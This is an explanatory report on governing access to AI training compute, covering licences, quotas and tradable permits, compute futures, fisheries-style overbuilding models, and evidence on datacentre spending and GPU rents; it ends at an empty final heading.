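# Allocating access to AI training compute: licences, property rights and datacentre overbuilding

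## What is allocated when access to compute is allocated?

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, which firms install by the thousand in datacentres. In most countries, anyone with enough money may buy or rent as much as suppliers will sell. Governments do intervene in limited ways. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes public investment in domestic capacity, controls on chip sales to competing countries, and subsidised access for users outside the big technology companies. Researchers have also proposed licences for large training runs and caps on total compute, with auctions as one way to divide the capped amount. Any such rule would change how much capacity firms build and which firms build it. The effect would depend on what the rule allocates, since "access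 to compute" can mean a machine, a power connection, a number of calculations or permission to start one project.

Developers use compute for training and inference. A training run is the computation that produces or further develops an AI model, and inference is running a finished model to answer requests or do tasks. Both are measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Much of the same hardware can do either job, so a rule that covers only training leaves chip owners free to use their chips for inference.

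### From chips to rented capacity

An AI chip is a processor packaged with very fast memory, and a shortage of either delays the finished product. Sastry and colleagues point out that a handful of firms dominate the design of these chips, their fabrication and the supply of the lithography machines that fabrication requires. A datacentre operator mounts the chips in servers, connects the servers into a cluster, and houses the cluster in a building with cooling and a grid connection. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Many operators rent out the capacity as cloud providers.

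People in the industry count datacentre capacity in chips or in megawatts. Since chips differ in speed, people often convert chip counts into equivalents of the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The world's stock of AI chips passed 15 million H100-equivalents and needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

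### The size of a training run

Four numbers give the FLOP of a run: how many chips it uses, the peak speed of each, the running time, and the utilisation rate. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, which is well below 100% because they wait for data and for one another. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 of them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

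10⁴ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Twice the chips would finish in 50 days, if utilisation held up, and half of them in 200.

One can also estimate the same figure from the model's size and the amount of training text. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) it processes. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission (2025) sets out both a hardware-based and an architecture-based method in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. A regulator with the data for both can check one against the other.

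### Four things a rule can limit

A limit on the stock of chips restricts what a firm or country can install, but leaves the owner free to choose between training and inference. The limit has to weight chips by performance, or firms will replace slow chips with the same number of fast ones. US export rules measure a chip's performance by its total processing performance (TPP). Even a tight limit on the stock does not forbid any particular training run, but it makes large runs slower.

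**An allocation can set how many megawatts a site may draw.** The 10,000 H100s above are rated at 700 watts each, so they need 7 megawatts, and the datacentre as a whole needs about 14. A 14-megawatt ceiling would constrain the operator today, but less so with each generation of hardware, because newer chips perform more operations per watt. The ceiling also applies to only one site, so a developer that reaches it can look for a second.

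An allocation can cap **the FLOP used in a period**, in which case idle chips do not count towards it. An allowance of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year would cover the example run once, or 35 runs of 10²⁴. Such a cap is difficult to meter because commercial units mostly measure machine time. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes one unit that equals an H100 running for an hour, and a Chinese unit, already used for billing, that equals 312 trillion operations a second for an hour. Neither determines how much work gets done, because two customers with the same GPU-hours (hours of one graphics processing unit, the usual type of AI chip) can differ widely in utilisation.

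**Single training runs above a threshold.** The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for training compute that triggers duties but does not prohibit anything. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, though a developer may contest the resulting classification with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The example run would cross that threshold on its 29th day. Fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data also count towards the total (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, 2025), so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages.

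A threshold of this kind does not cap the total. At 40% utilisation, 15 million H100-equivalents could complete more than 5,000 runs of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year if they did nothing else. A government could also restrict large runs without limiting the number of chips. For example, Sastry and colleagues discuss physically limiting the networking between chips, which would make it hard to join enough of them into one cluster.

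### Four kinds of access

Whatever quantity a rule limits, the authority still has to decide what sort of right each user gets.

| Kind of access | Who can exclude whom | For how long | Can the holder sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted purchase | An owner can keep others off its own chips, but cannot stop them buying more | The life of the chip or the rental contract | Yes for a chip; for a rental, if the contract permits |
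| Licence with no quantity attached | The state excludes firms without a licence; licensees cannot exclude one another | Until the licence expires or the state revokes it | Usually not, since it names a holder or a project |
| Fixed quota | No other user can take the holder's stated amount | The quota period | No |
| Tradable permit | No other user can take the stated amount, which passes to the buyer on a sale | The term of the permit | Yes |

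The choice of what to allocate can affect both how many chips are installed and who gets them. In a hypothetical case, ten developers each want 200,000 chips, and the government wants to keep the total at one million. If purchases are unrestricted, the developers install two million, provided suppliers can deliver them. Requiring a licence changes nothing if all ten qualify, because permission to build neither guarantees nor limits the number of chips. If the government adds a cap of one million but doesn't divide it among the developers, the five that build fastest take all of it.

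Under fixed quotas, each developer gets, say, 100,000 chips' worth of compute and has no reason to hurry. But if one developer's plans shrink to 50,000, the rest goes unused while another developer that would have paid for it goes short. Tradable permits let the first sell its surplus to the second. Quotas and permits are both exclusive entitlements, and they differ only in the right to sell. The state chooses separately how to hand them out initially. It can auction them, divide them equally, or give them free to firms according to past use or existing capacity, which economists call grandfathering.

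In practice these kinds overlap. A licence that sets a maximum number of chips is partly a cap on its holder, but it doesn't guarantee the holder any chips in a shortage. A permit that the state can cancel at will is worth little more than a licence, whatever the statute calls it.

### How compute is allocated now

Without a public rationing scheme, access to compute depends first on who owns it. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. (Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies.) The figures come from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, so the increase is more certain than the exact percentages. Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and instead get access to them through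 contracts.

The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), distinguishes four ways to buy compute in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026): on-demand, spot, reserved and committed. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can leave at any time. Spot customers pay less for spare capacity, which the provider can usually take back. A reservation holds a stated number of chips for a term, while a commitment obliges the customer to buy a certain amount over months or years. The CFTC's preliminary understanding is that private two-party deals account for most of the economic value, at prices the parties seldom disclose. According to Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, an executive who wants compute phones a cloud provider and asks for a price.

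A reservation resembles a private quota. No other customer can take those chips during its term, and the holder may or may not be free to pass them on. Salmon reports that two companies, Auctionomics and OneChronos, plan to make resale routine through combinatorial auctions. In these auctions, a bidder can ask for a bundle, such as an unbroken stretch of time, or name substitutes, such as more hours on older chips at a lower price. Brokers already do some of this by hand. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that one of them, Ornn, routes capacity to startups that want short contracts.

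When chips are short, price only partly determines who gets them, because the maker also chooses whose orders to fill first. Nvidia has made many of these choices, since it has over 80% of the market according to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026). The same paper reports that the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the 2023 shortage and that speculators hoarded chips, but the work it cites there dates from 2014, nine years before the shortage.

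Sellers may also hold compute back when they have plenty. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) models a provider that sells immediate service at a full price π and work that can wait (two hours, or a day) at a spot price p. Buyers' valuations are spread evenly from zero to π, so if buyers would take an amount Λ for free, they buy Λ(1 − p/π) at the spot price. If spare capacity is ample and costs nothing to run, revenue peaks at p = π/2. At that price, the provider turns away half of the work that can wait while chips stand idle. The figure of one half depends on the model's assumptions, since real providers face competitors and electricity bills, but providers do have an incentive to hold compute back where sellers are few.

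In 2026 exchanges added compute futures, contracts that pay out according to a later rental price. CME Group (2026), a Chicago exchange operator, announced the first plan in May with the data firm Silicon Data, and later set 5 October as the start date for contracts on the H100 and newer B200 chips. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for an average month, and expiry dates run up to 36 months ahead, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. The October date passed without regulatory approval. The review runs to 8 January 2027, according to *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue* (2026), a release marking the opening of a rival European market on 3 December 2026. Contracts there settle in cash against rental indexes from the data firm Compute Desk (2026).

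A developer can use futures to hedge against a rise in the rental price of compute. The example run needs 24 million GPU-hours, or about 33,000 contracts of CME's size. If the developer buys them at $3.00 an hour and the index is at $3.50 on expiry, each contract pays $365 and the whole position pays $12 million, which covers the rise in the rental bill. The CFTC expects most early contracts to settle in cash, because delivering the compute itself is difficult, so a developer that finds every provider sold out would receive the $12 million but still be unable to do the training run. The hedge also depends on how closely the index tracks the rent the developer actually pays. The CFTC doubts that compute is standardised enough yet, and asks how to stop a large provider from moving an index by adjusting its own posted rates.

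### Property in a chip and the right to train with it

The owner of a chip has the right to use it, lease it, sell it and exclude others from it. Sastry and colleagues give this excludability as one reason why governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, which people can copy. But owning a chip does not settle whether the owner may carry out a given training run on it. The AI Act's duties fall on the provider of the model, whoever owns the hardware.

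The distinction between owning and using compute matters for any quota, because owners and users are different firms. A quota for owners would go mostly to five companies, and developers that rent compute would depend on those companies for the right to train as well as for the machines. A quota for users would need a definition of use, which is hard to write. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes arrangements in which a partner company runs a developer's models on compute that the developer may not control and so may be unable to move to research. A regulator would have to decide whether that compute counts against the developer's quota or the partner's.

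An owner of chips can also lose out when other firms install more. A firm with 10,000 chips keeps them all, but the rent they earn and the lead they give it can shrink as the total grows. A long reservation gives a developer no more protection than ownership, since a contract cannot bind firms that never signed it. Only an exclusive entitlement to part of a capped total would secure a firm's share, and that requires an authority with power over all the users.

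## When does access without exclusive rights lead to overbuilding?

Fishers own their boats, as cloud companies own their chips, but nobody owns a fish until someone catches it. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) traces most of the economic troubles of fishing to this fact. A fishery open to everyone yields no economic rent, which is income above all the costs of earning it, including a normal return on the boats. A newcomer compares the cost of a boat with the value of the average catch. Part of that catch would otherwise have gone to existing boats, but the newcomer ignores this loss because it falls on their owners. Boats keep arriving until the average one only breaks even. By then, the surplus the fishery could have produced has been spent on boats, a loss economists call rent dissipation.

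Garrett Hardin's better-known essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) stressed coercive limits on use. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's account conceptually flawed and contrasts it with the earlier writing on property rights, including Gordon's. The difference matters once a government intervenes, because a limit on the total catch can save the fish and still leave the incentive to buy boats. Munro, in *The Effect of Introducing Individual Harvest Quotas Upon Fleet Capacity*, calls this regulated open access. Managers cap the season's catch, but no boat has a share of it and nobody effectively controls the size or power of the fleet.

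In *A Model of Regulated Open Access Resource Use*, Homans and Wilen (1997) model how regulators and firms respond to each other, using estimates from the North Pacific halibut fishery. Regulators choose a catch that keeps the stock safe, then set the season length that will produce it, given the size of the fleet. Firms add capacity until the rents are gone under that season. A bigger fleet means a shorter season, so regulators can hit the catch target every year even as the rents disappear.

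According to Munro, if K boats share operating profits with a present value of PV, and each boat costs c, owners keep buying boats until c = PV/K, even though a much smaller fleet could land the whole catch. In this account, there are so many owners that each ignores its own effect on the average profit per boat. A handful of AI developers would consider that effect, so analysing them requires a model in which the number of firms matters.

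### A contest for shares of a fixed total

Suppose a government caps each year's training at the amount that 20 units of datacentre capacity can do by running all year. It gives nobody a share, and firms may train until they reach the total. Using the whole cap is worth V = $100bn to them over the life of the equipment, after running costs. A unit costs c = $1bn to build. Everyone starts on 1 January at full speed, so each firm's share of the training equals its share of the capacity. A firm that builds kᵢ units, when all firms together have K, makes a profit of

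V × kᵢ/K − c × kᵢ

Another unit raises the firm's share, but also dilutes the units it already has, because K grows too. The gain from a small addition is V(K − kᵢ)/K², and the firm stops building when this has fallen to c. If n firms are alike, each has K/n units, and the condition becomes

V(n − 1)/(nK) = c, or cK = V(n − 1)/n

The left side of the last equation is the firms' total spending on capacity. It doesn't depend on the price of a unit, so when units get cheaper, the firms buy more of them and spend the same amount.

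With five firms, combined spending is $80bn, which buys 80 units, or 16 each. Each firm spends $16bn to receive $20bn of value, so it keeps $4bn. Under fixed quotas of one fifth each, a firm would build only the four units it could use and would keep $16bn. The 60 extra units bring the industry to its annual cap by the end of March but add no training.

One firm can't prevent overbuilding by holding back. If each firm starts with four units, a firm that adds a fifth raises its share from 4/20 to 5/21, which is worth about $3.8bn more to it and costs $1bn. The other firms have the same incentive to add units, and they can all foresee the overbuilding that results.

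In the model, overbuilding starts only when V(n − 1)/n exceeds the cost of the capacity that the cap requires, here $20bn. For five firms, that means V must be above $25bn. If the cap is worth $22bn, they build only 20 units. The result also depends on how strongly capacity affects shares. If shares were proportional to the square root of capacity rather than to capacity, the firms would spend half as much.

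**First come, first served** causes a different kind of waste. Suppose the authority caps installed capacity at 20 units and refuses everyone else once they are built. Firms cannot build 80, but each of the 20 places brings $5bn of value for $1bn of construction, so a firm would pay up to $4bn more to get in before the cap is reached. It could pay contractors for speed, buy generators while it waits for the grid, or install chips years before it has work for them. If the firms are equally quick, competition pushes the extra spending towards $4bn a unit. A naturally faster firm needs to spend only enough to stay just ahead of the next one, and keeps the rest. Counting megawatts would not reveal this waste, because installed capacity would still be 20 units.

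| Rule | Units built | Combined spending | Left for the firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas | 20 | $20bn | $80bn |
| Undivided cap, two firms | 50 | $50bn | $50bn |
| Undivided cap, five firms | 80 | $80bn | $20bn |
| Undivided cap, very many firms | Nearly 100 | Nearly $100bn | Almost nothing |
| First come, first served | 20 | $20bn, plus up to $80bn on speed | $80bn at most, possibly nothing |

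The row for very many firms is Gordon's fishery, with Munro's c = PV/K.

### Halibut before and after quotas

British Columbia's halibut fishery went through three sets of rules in under 15 years. In 1979 Canada limited the fleet to 435 licensed boats but did not divide the catch among them. In 1991 it gave each boat a quota, a fixed percentage of the permitted catch, and in 1993 it let owners lease quota to one another for a season, within limits. Munro gives figures for the fleet under each set of rules.

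| Year | Rule | Active boats | Season (days) | Catch (million lb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Licence, no quota | 333 | 65 | 5.7 |
| 1990 | Licence, no quota | 435 | 6 | 8.6 |
| 1992 | Fixed quota, almost no transfers | 431 | 240 | 7.5 |
| 1993 | Quota with some leasing | 351 | 245 | 10.6 |
| 1998 | Quota with some leasing | 288 | 245 | 12.9 |

The number of licences stayed within the limit, but the limit had very little effect because owners fitted better gear, which the licence did not restrict. The number of active boats rose by less than a third between 1980 and 1990, while the catch per day of open season rose more than sixteenfold. Better gear does not explain all of that increase, because halibut were also more plentiful by 1990. Crews fished in dangerous conditions, managers could not keep the catch within the cap, and processors had to freeze most of the fish because it arrived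 all at once.

Quotas ended the short season immediately, but the fleet stayed the same size for two years and shrank only when owners could lease out their quotas. Owners leased out 19% of the quota in 1993 and 44% by 1996. According to Munro, this is because a boat owner with a quota and a paid-for boat has no reason to leave unless somebody will pay for the quota. A fixed share stops owners from gaining by buying more gear, but it doesn't reduce the gear they already have.

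The province's sablefish fishery supports this reading. Its fleet had also grown under licences, from 23 active boats in 1983 to 47 in 1989. Quotas began in 1990, and owners could lease them from the start. The fleet fell to 30 boats in the first year. Two fisheries are limited evidence, but they had similar boats, gear problems and regulators, and in both the fleet shrank after owners gained the right to trade quotas.

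Estimates of idle capacity are less clear. Squires, Jeon and colleagues, in *Tradeable Property Rights and Overcapacity*, compared the actual halibut catch with what the boats could have caught without limits. On the averages that Munro reproduces, the boats used 47% of their capacity in 1988, 23% in 1991 and 55% in 1994. The drop in 1991 is weak evidence against quotas, because managers had cut the permitted catch by over 40% while the stock had hardly changed. As Munro says, nobody can tell whether the fleet would have grown further without quotas. Grafton, Squires and Fox (2000), in *Private Property and Economic Efficiency*, also warn that the gains may take several years and that restrictions on transfer can compromise them. The fleet did keep shrinking for a long time. *Deeper Dive*, by the industry group Wild Pacific Halibut, counts about 140 to 170 boats now fishing, although there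 are still 435 licences.

Alaska kept its undivided cap on the halibut catch until 1995. By then managers were opening many areas for 24 hours at a time, according to Hartley and Fina's *Changes in Fleet Capacity Following the Introduction of Individual Vessel Quotas*. The number of owners landing halibut had risen from 3,472 in 1984 to 4,206 in 1990. Some had come because they expected managers to restrict entry soon and believed that a record of fishing would earn them a place, a motive that is not part of the contest described above. The regional council tried to discourage this by not counting catches after 1990 when it allocated quotas, but it still gave shares to 4,816 owners, more than had fished in any of the preceding years. In 1999, under the quotas, 1,613 boats landed halibut during a 245-day season.

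That was still a lot of boats. They averaged just under five trips each, and Hartley and Fina think a boat fishing full-time could make 25, which would make the fleet up to five times larger than necessary. They also warn against taking the calculation too seriously. Before quotas, Alaska's halibut boats earned less than a quarter of their revenue from halibut. A boat that needed only one day to catch its halibut spent the rest of the year fishing for salmon, crab and other fish. The short season was therefore evidence that boats were racing to catch halibut, but much weaker evidence of how many boats Alaska had to spare.

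### Thirty-nine fisheries

Halibut is a risky case to generalise from because it became famous for its absurd season. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, studied 39 US fisheries that had adopted catch shares, the American name for dividing a capped catch into quotas for individuals or groups. They matched each fishery with a similar one that had not adopted them, and compared the timing of the catch in both, before and after the change. They estimated the average effect in two ways, by pooling the data and by combining the separate estimates for each pair.

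According to Birkenbach's *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"*, fishers with catch shares took on average about a month longer to bring in 80% of the year's catch, a much smaller change than in British Columbia. Some fisheries had already lengthened their seasons by other means, and in a few the season became shorter after catch shares were introduced. In New England, for example, the cod season lengthened while the haddock season shortened (Birkenbach 2018, *More Value From the Same Fish*). Fishers who hold quotas for several species may catch a low-priced one quickly to leave more time for a valuable one.

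The comparison is the best available test of whether dividing a cap slows racing, and it is fairly convincing. But it measures the timing of catches, not the size of fleets. The evidence that an undivided cap leads to surplus boats still comes mainly from histories such as the two from British Columbia.

The evidence that quotas raise prices is weaker. *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, by Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues, reviews earlier research on halibut in British Columbia. After quotas, wholesalers there sold 94% of their halibut fresh, up from 42%, and the price at the dock rose by 22% to 34%. The premium for British Columbia's halibut over Alaskan halibut, which boats were still catching in short openings, rose from 15% to 70%. But when the paper tested prices across the same 39 US fisheries, they tended to rise for species with a good fresh market and not for others.

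Dividing the catch also meant deciding who would own the shares. Canada grandfathered its halibut quotas, basing 70% of a boat's quota on its best recent annual catch and 30% on its length, ICSF's *Canada* reports. The plan had the support of 70% of boat owners. The crew union opposed it, and so did the large processors, whose freezing plants had protected them from smaller rivals. Alaska gave crews no quota, partly because it had no official record of who had worked on which boat.

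Some of the savings come from consolidation, which may benefit the remaining owners without benefiting the community, as Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith concede in *Slowing the race to fish*. Alaska limited trading for this reason and ended up with a larger fleet than it needed. British Columbia at first banned most trading for the same reason, although Munro found no perceptible shift in boat ownership between 1990 and 1999.

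### What is open to all in AI?

Chips correspond to the boats. They are private property, and if a firm can rent out a chip for more than it costs, building it harms nobody in the way Gordon described. The fisheries result carries over only if firms share something limited and each firm's portion depends on what it has built.

An undivided cap on training would meet that description, and the halibut season suggests there would be a few months of very large runs, then none until January. Chip owners would presumably turn to inference for the rest of the year, as the boats turned to salmon, but this would not fully solve the problem of waste. Suppose a unit could earn back half of its cost from inference. Because its net cost would then be only $0.5bn, the five firms would build 160 units instead of 80, and their spending net of inference income would still be $80bn. (In reality the earnings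 would fall as more capacity came into use, so 160 is too high.) The extra units would involve no waste only if inference covered their full cost, and firms would then have built them without any contest. Hartley and Fina saw the same effect in Alaska, where people joined the halibut fishery easily because they already had boats for something else.

Firms could start overbuilding before a cap takes effect. If they expect a future government to grandfather quotas according to installed capacity, each unit they install beforehand would increase their share. By the same arithmetic, five firms would build 80 units to qualify for quotas that cover only 20. Fixed quotas therefore avoid this waste only if firms cannot increase their quotas by building more. The government can ensure this by basing quotas on capacity at a past date, provided firms believe that it will not change the date.

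Grid connections are a second possible case. When a grid operator serves applicants in the order they apply, firms race to apply early, and if applying costs little, they have a reason to apply for more sites than they intend to use. This lengthens the queue but doesn't necessarily increase the number of chips installed.

The third is the profit from leading the market. The analogy is looser here because no authority limits this profit or divides it according to how many chips each developer has. But customers will spend a limited amount on AI in a given year, and a developer that improves its model takes part of its new revenue from rivals. Economists have studied this in work on excess entry and innovation races.

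### Excess entry

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, consider a market in which firms sell the same product and each pays a set-up cost to join. They call it business stealing when a new entrant causes the existing firms to sell less. With N firms in the market, one more changes the total benefit to society by

the entrant's profit + N × (price − marginal cost) × (change in each firm's output)

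The last term is negative when the entrant takes sales from others. Each lost sale was worth more than it cost to produce, and the entrant ignores that loss. A firm can therefore profit by entering even when society would be better off if it stayed out.

Training corresponds to the set-up cost, because a developer pays for it before serving its first customer and much of the computation may repeat what rivals have already done. In Mankiw and Whinston's simplest example, seven firms enter where three would be best, and 26 where eight would be. The welfare losses are proportionally smaller, at 7.8% of the value that the market could produce in the first case and 3.8% in the second. If the firms also keep prices at the monopoly level, entry turns all of their profit into set-up costs, and the loss approaches half as each firm's set-up cost becomes small.

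In this model, entry raises total output and lowers the price, but it wastes resources by repeating set-up costs. The analogue in AI would be too much compute for training near-identical models, but not too much for answering customers. The result depends on firms charging more than marginal cost. If they take the market price as given, free entry produces the right number of firms, leaving aside the fact that firms come in whole numbers. Where free entry produces too many firms, Mankiw and Whinston suggest a tax on entry, such as a licence fee.

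### Innovation races

Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) replaces the ongoing market with a single prize, which goes to the first firm to succeed. Spending more makes early success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. For any given number of rivals, each firm spends more than would be best for society, because part of its spending goes towards beating a rival who would have succeeded soon afterwards anyway, which benefits no one else.

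A simpler example, without the timing, shows the size of the effect. Suppose the prize is $100bn, each project costs $20bn and has an even chance of success, and luck decides who was first if several succeed. One project has an expected value of $50bn. A second raises the chance that someone succeeds to 75%, which adds $25bn and justifies its cost. A third adds only $12.5bn, less than it costs. But the third firm would have an equal share of the 87.5% chance that someone succeeds, worth $29bn, so it goes ahead. A fourth firm can expect $23bn and also joins, while a fifth would expect only $19bn and stays out. The four projects have an expected net value of $14bn, compared with $35bn for two.

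How closely AI resembles a winner-take-all race is a matter of judgement. Several developers sell comparable models at the same time, so a developer in second place can still earn revenue, and one that loses can still use its datacentres for inference. Loury's result applies more strongly if the leader's advantage lasts. It may also apply if firms merely expect the advantage to last, since they invest based on their expectations.

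### When firms build too little

In the race example, the winner collects the whole $100bn. If rivals can copy its methods, or customers gain far more than they pay, the winner may collect only $30bn. The first project then has an expected return of $15bn but costs $20bn, so nobody starts, although society would gain from two projects. Published research could have this effect in AI, since a discovery that makes training cheaper helps everyone who reads about it. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014) similarly proves that too few firms enter a market if a new firm increases its rivals' business instead of taking it.

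Product variety also works against overbuilding. Mankiw and Whinston show that a firm with a distinctive product creates value for customers that it cannot fully charge for, and this can outweigh business stealing. A developer that trains a model for a neglected language might be an example, though a fifth general-purpose chatbot probably is not. Even when products are identical, the market can have one firm too few. In one of their cases, a monopolist faces no competition because a second firm would start a price war and never recover its set-up cost. The market then loses up to a quarter of its potential value.

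A cloud provider with few competitors may also keep prices up by leaving existing chips idle or building less capacity than customers would pay for. An industry in a race could therefore use too much compute on rival training runs and still offer too little inference at too high a price.

### The conditions for overbuilding

Overbuilding of the kind seen in fisheries requires a limited total, at least two firms, and a rule or market that gives more of the total to firms that have built more. Exclusive entitlements remove the last condition, provided that firms cannot enlarge them by building. The total must also be valuable enough relative to the capacity needed to use it. Firms have little reason to compete for shares if the cap is barely below what they would have done anyway, and much more if it is tight and the capped activity is very profitable.

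If chipmakers could deliver only 40 units to the five firms in the example, the firms would still spend $80bn, because their total spending does not depend on the unit price. Each unit would sell for $2bn, and half of the money would be extra profit for the chipmakers. The firms would have 20 surplus units instead of 60. A chip shortage can therefore hide this kind of contest, because developers still lose their rents but much of the money goes to chipmakers as profit instead of into idle datacentres.

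All of this assumes that regulators can maintain the cap, which surplus capacity makes harder. In the model in Copeland and Taylor's *Trade tragedy and the commons*, countries whose enforcement power is weak relative to their overcapacity have de facto open access in the long run and earn no rents. British Columbia's managers exceeded their catch limits when the fleet was at its largest. An AI regulator would face firms with four times the capacity they could lawfully use for training, and each firm would profit from cheating or from lobbying for a higher cap.

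Firms can also build too much by overestimating demand, even when none of these conditions holds. Exclusive entitlements would not prevent that, because a quota holder can misjudge the market as easily as anyone else.

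## Is datacentre capacity being overbuilt now?

People who say that datacentres are overbuilt may mean that chips stand idle, that the investment will not earn back its cost, or that rivalry leads firms to build more than is good for society. Each can be true without the others. A datacentre can run at full load and still lose money because rents are too low. Several developers can also keep every chip busy and make a profit while duplicating much of each other's training.

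Utilisation figures are the most direct evidence of idle chips. Low rents are also evidence, because an owner with spare chips will usually accept any price above running costs, unless it is big enough to gain from keeping them off the market. Whether a datacentre earns back its cost depends on rents over its whole life, so nobody can be certain until the chips are old. Overbuilding caused by rivalry is even harder to measure, because it requires knowing how much firms would have built if they gained nothing by taking customers from each other.

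### Spending and who pays for it

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210bn in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this is not for AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51bn of the company's $79bn. The four companies' forecasts for the full year add up to $720–740bn, and Amazon and Google have said they will spend more in 2027.

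Until recently these companies could pay for nearly all of this from their own earnings. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell from $209bn to $62bn in a year, and Fitzgerald reports that it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter. They have started to borrow heavily as a result. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle together issued $218bn of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Google's parent, Alphabet, also raised $12.4bn in the third quarter by selling new shares, according to *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

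Capital spending understates what the companies have committed, because they also lease datacentres that other investors build. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites an estimate from the ratings agency Moody's that the largest cloud companies have promised about $970bn in lease payments, of which $660bn does not yet appear on their balance sheets. The paper's main example is Hyperion, a 2-gigawatt site that Meta will use. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and the joint venture then borrowed $27bn towards a total cost of about $30bn. Meta has agreed to rent the site from 2029 under five leases of four years each. It may leave at the end of any lease, but if the site then sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta pays the difference.

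An arrangement like this shifts less risk away from Meta than it seems to. If Meta has overestimated its needs, it bears much of the loss under the guarantee, and the lenders lose money only if Meta cannot pay. Van Nieuwerburgh is more worried about the wider market, where lenders who plan to sell their loans may check them less carefully. Such easy credit could produce surplus datacentres even if developers were not racing each other.

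### Will the chips earn back their cost?

Whether datacentre capacity is being overbuilt depends largely on how long chips keep generating revenue. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for AI training costs $8.2bn, with $5.6bn for computing equipment and $2.6bn for the buildings and power supply. Alphabet's accounts generally assume that servers last six years. If the computing equipment lasts that long and the buildings and power supply last 20 years, the campus must take in about $1.1bn a year just to recover the original outlay. If the equipment lasts only three years, that figure rises to $2.0bn.

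His figures imply that such a campus holds roughly 100,000 GPUs. If customers rented every GPU all year round, the owner would need to charge $1.20 per GPU-hour with a six-year life and $2.26 with a three-year life, before interest, electricity and staff. If half the hours went unsold, both figures would double.

Sceptics doubt that servers will last six years. DSHR's Blog (2025) argues that the big companies have unrealistically lengthened the official lives of their servers, which reduces their reported depreciation and raises their reported profits. If the sceptics are right, rents for old chips should fall quickly as better chips arrive, but H100 rents have risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks one-year contracts, while EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares completed rentals at smaller cloud companies with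 advertised prices.

| Date | What the price covers | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts | 1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts | 2.35 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Completed rentals, smaller clouds | 2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Advertised, on demand | 3.53 |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable, but the completed-rental index was still rising over the month to mid-October. Even the A100, a six-year-old chip, cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January, according to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Across all the models the firm tracked, rents were 9% to 143% above the level they would have reached by losing value evenly over six years. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and its data come from the compute broker Ornn, so neither is disinterested.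 Reliable price data are also new. S&P Global Energy only began publishing daily assessments of GPU rents in late 2026, because contracts differ so much that buyers struggled to compare them.

Still, there is strong evidence that American chips are in demand. A new campus would hold faster chips than the H100, and even the H100 rents for more than $2.26 an hour. At that price, interest and electricity would use up most of the margin if the chips had a useful life of three years, but the investment would be comfortably profitable over six years if rents held.

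Whether rents hold up depends on where the money comes from. Some comes from customers. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7bn in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating income tripled to $11.1bn, although these figures include ordinary cloud services and sales of Google's own chips. SemiAnalysis reports that the annualised revenue of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rose from $9bn to over $25bn in about a quarter. But SemiAnalysis also lists money AI developers have raised from investors as a source of demand for GPUs. To that extent, rents could fall quickly if investors lost confidence in AI. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that the cloud companies depend on a small number of such developers.

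Meta uses most of its chips for its own products. In October it told investors that its Muse models take a lot of compute to run and that it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If it succeeds, the same amount of use will need far fewer chips, and Meta will have a surplus unless people use the models many times more, which it expects.

### A shortage now and a glut later

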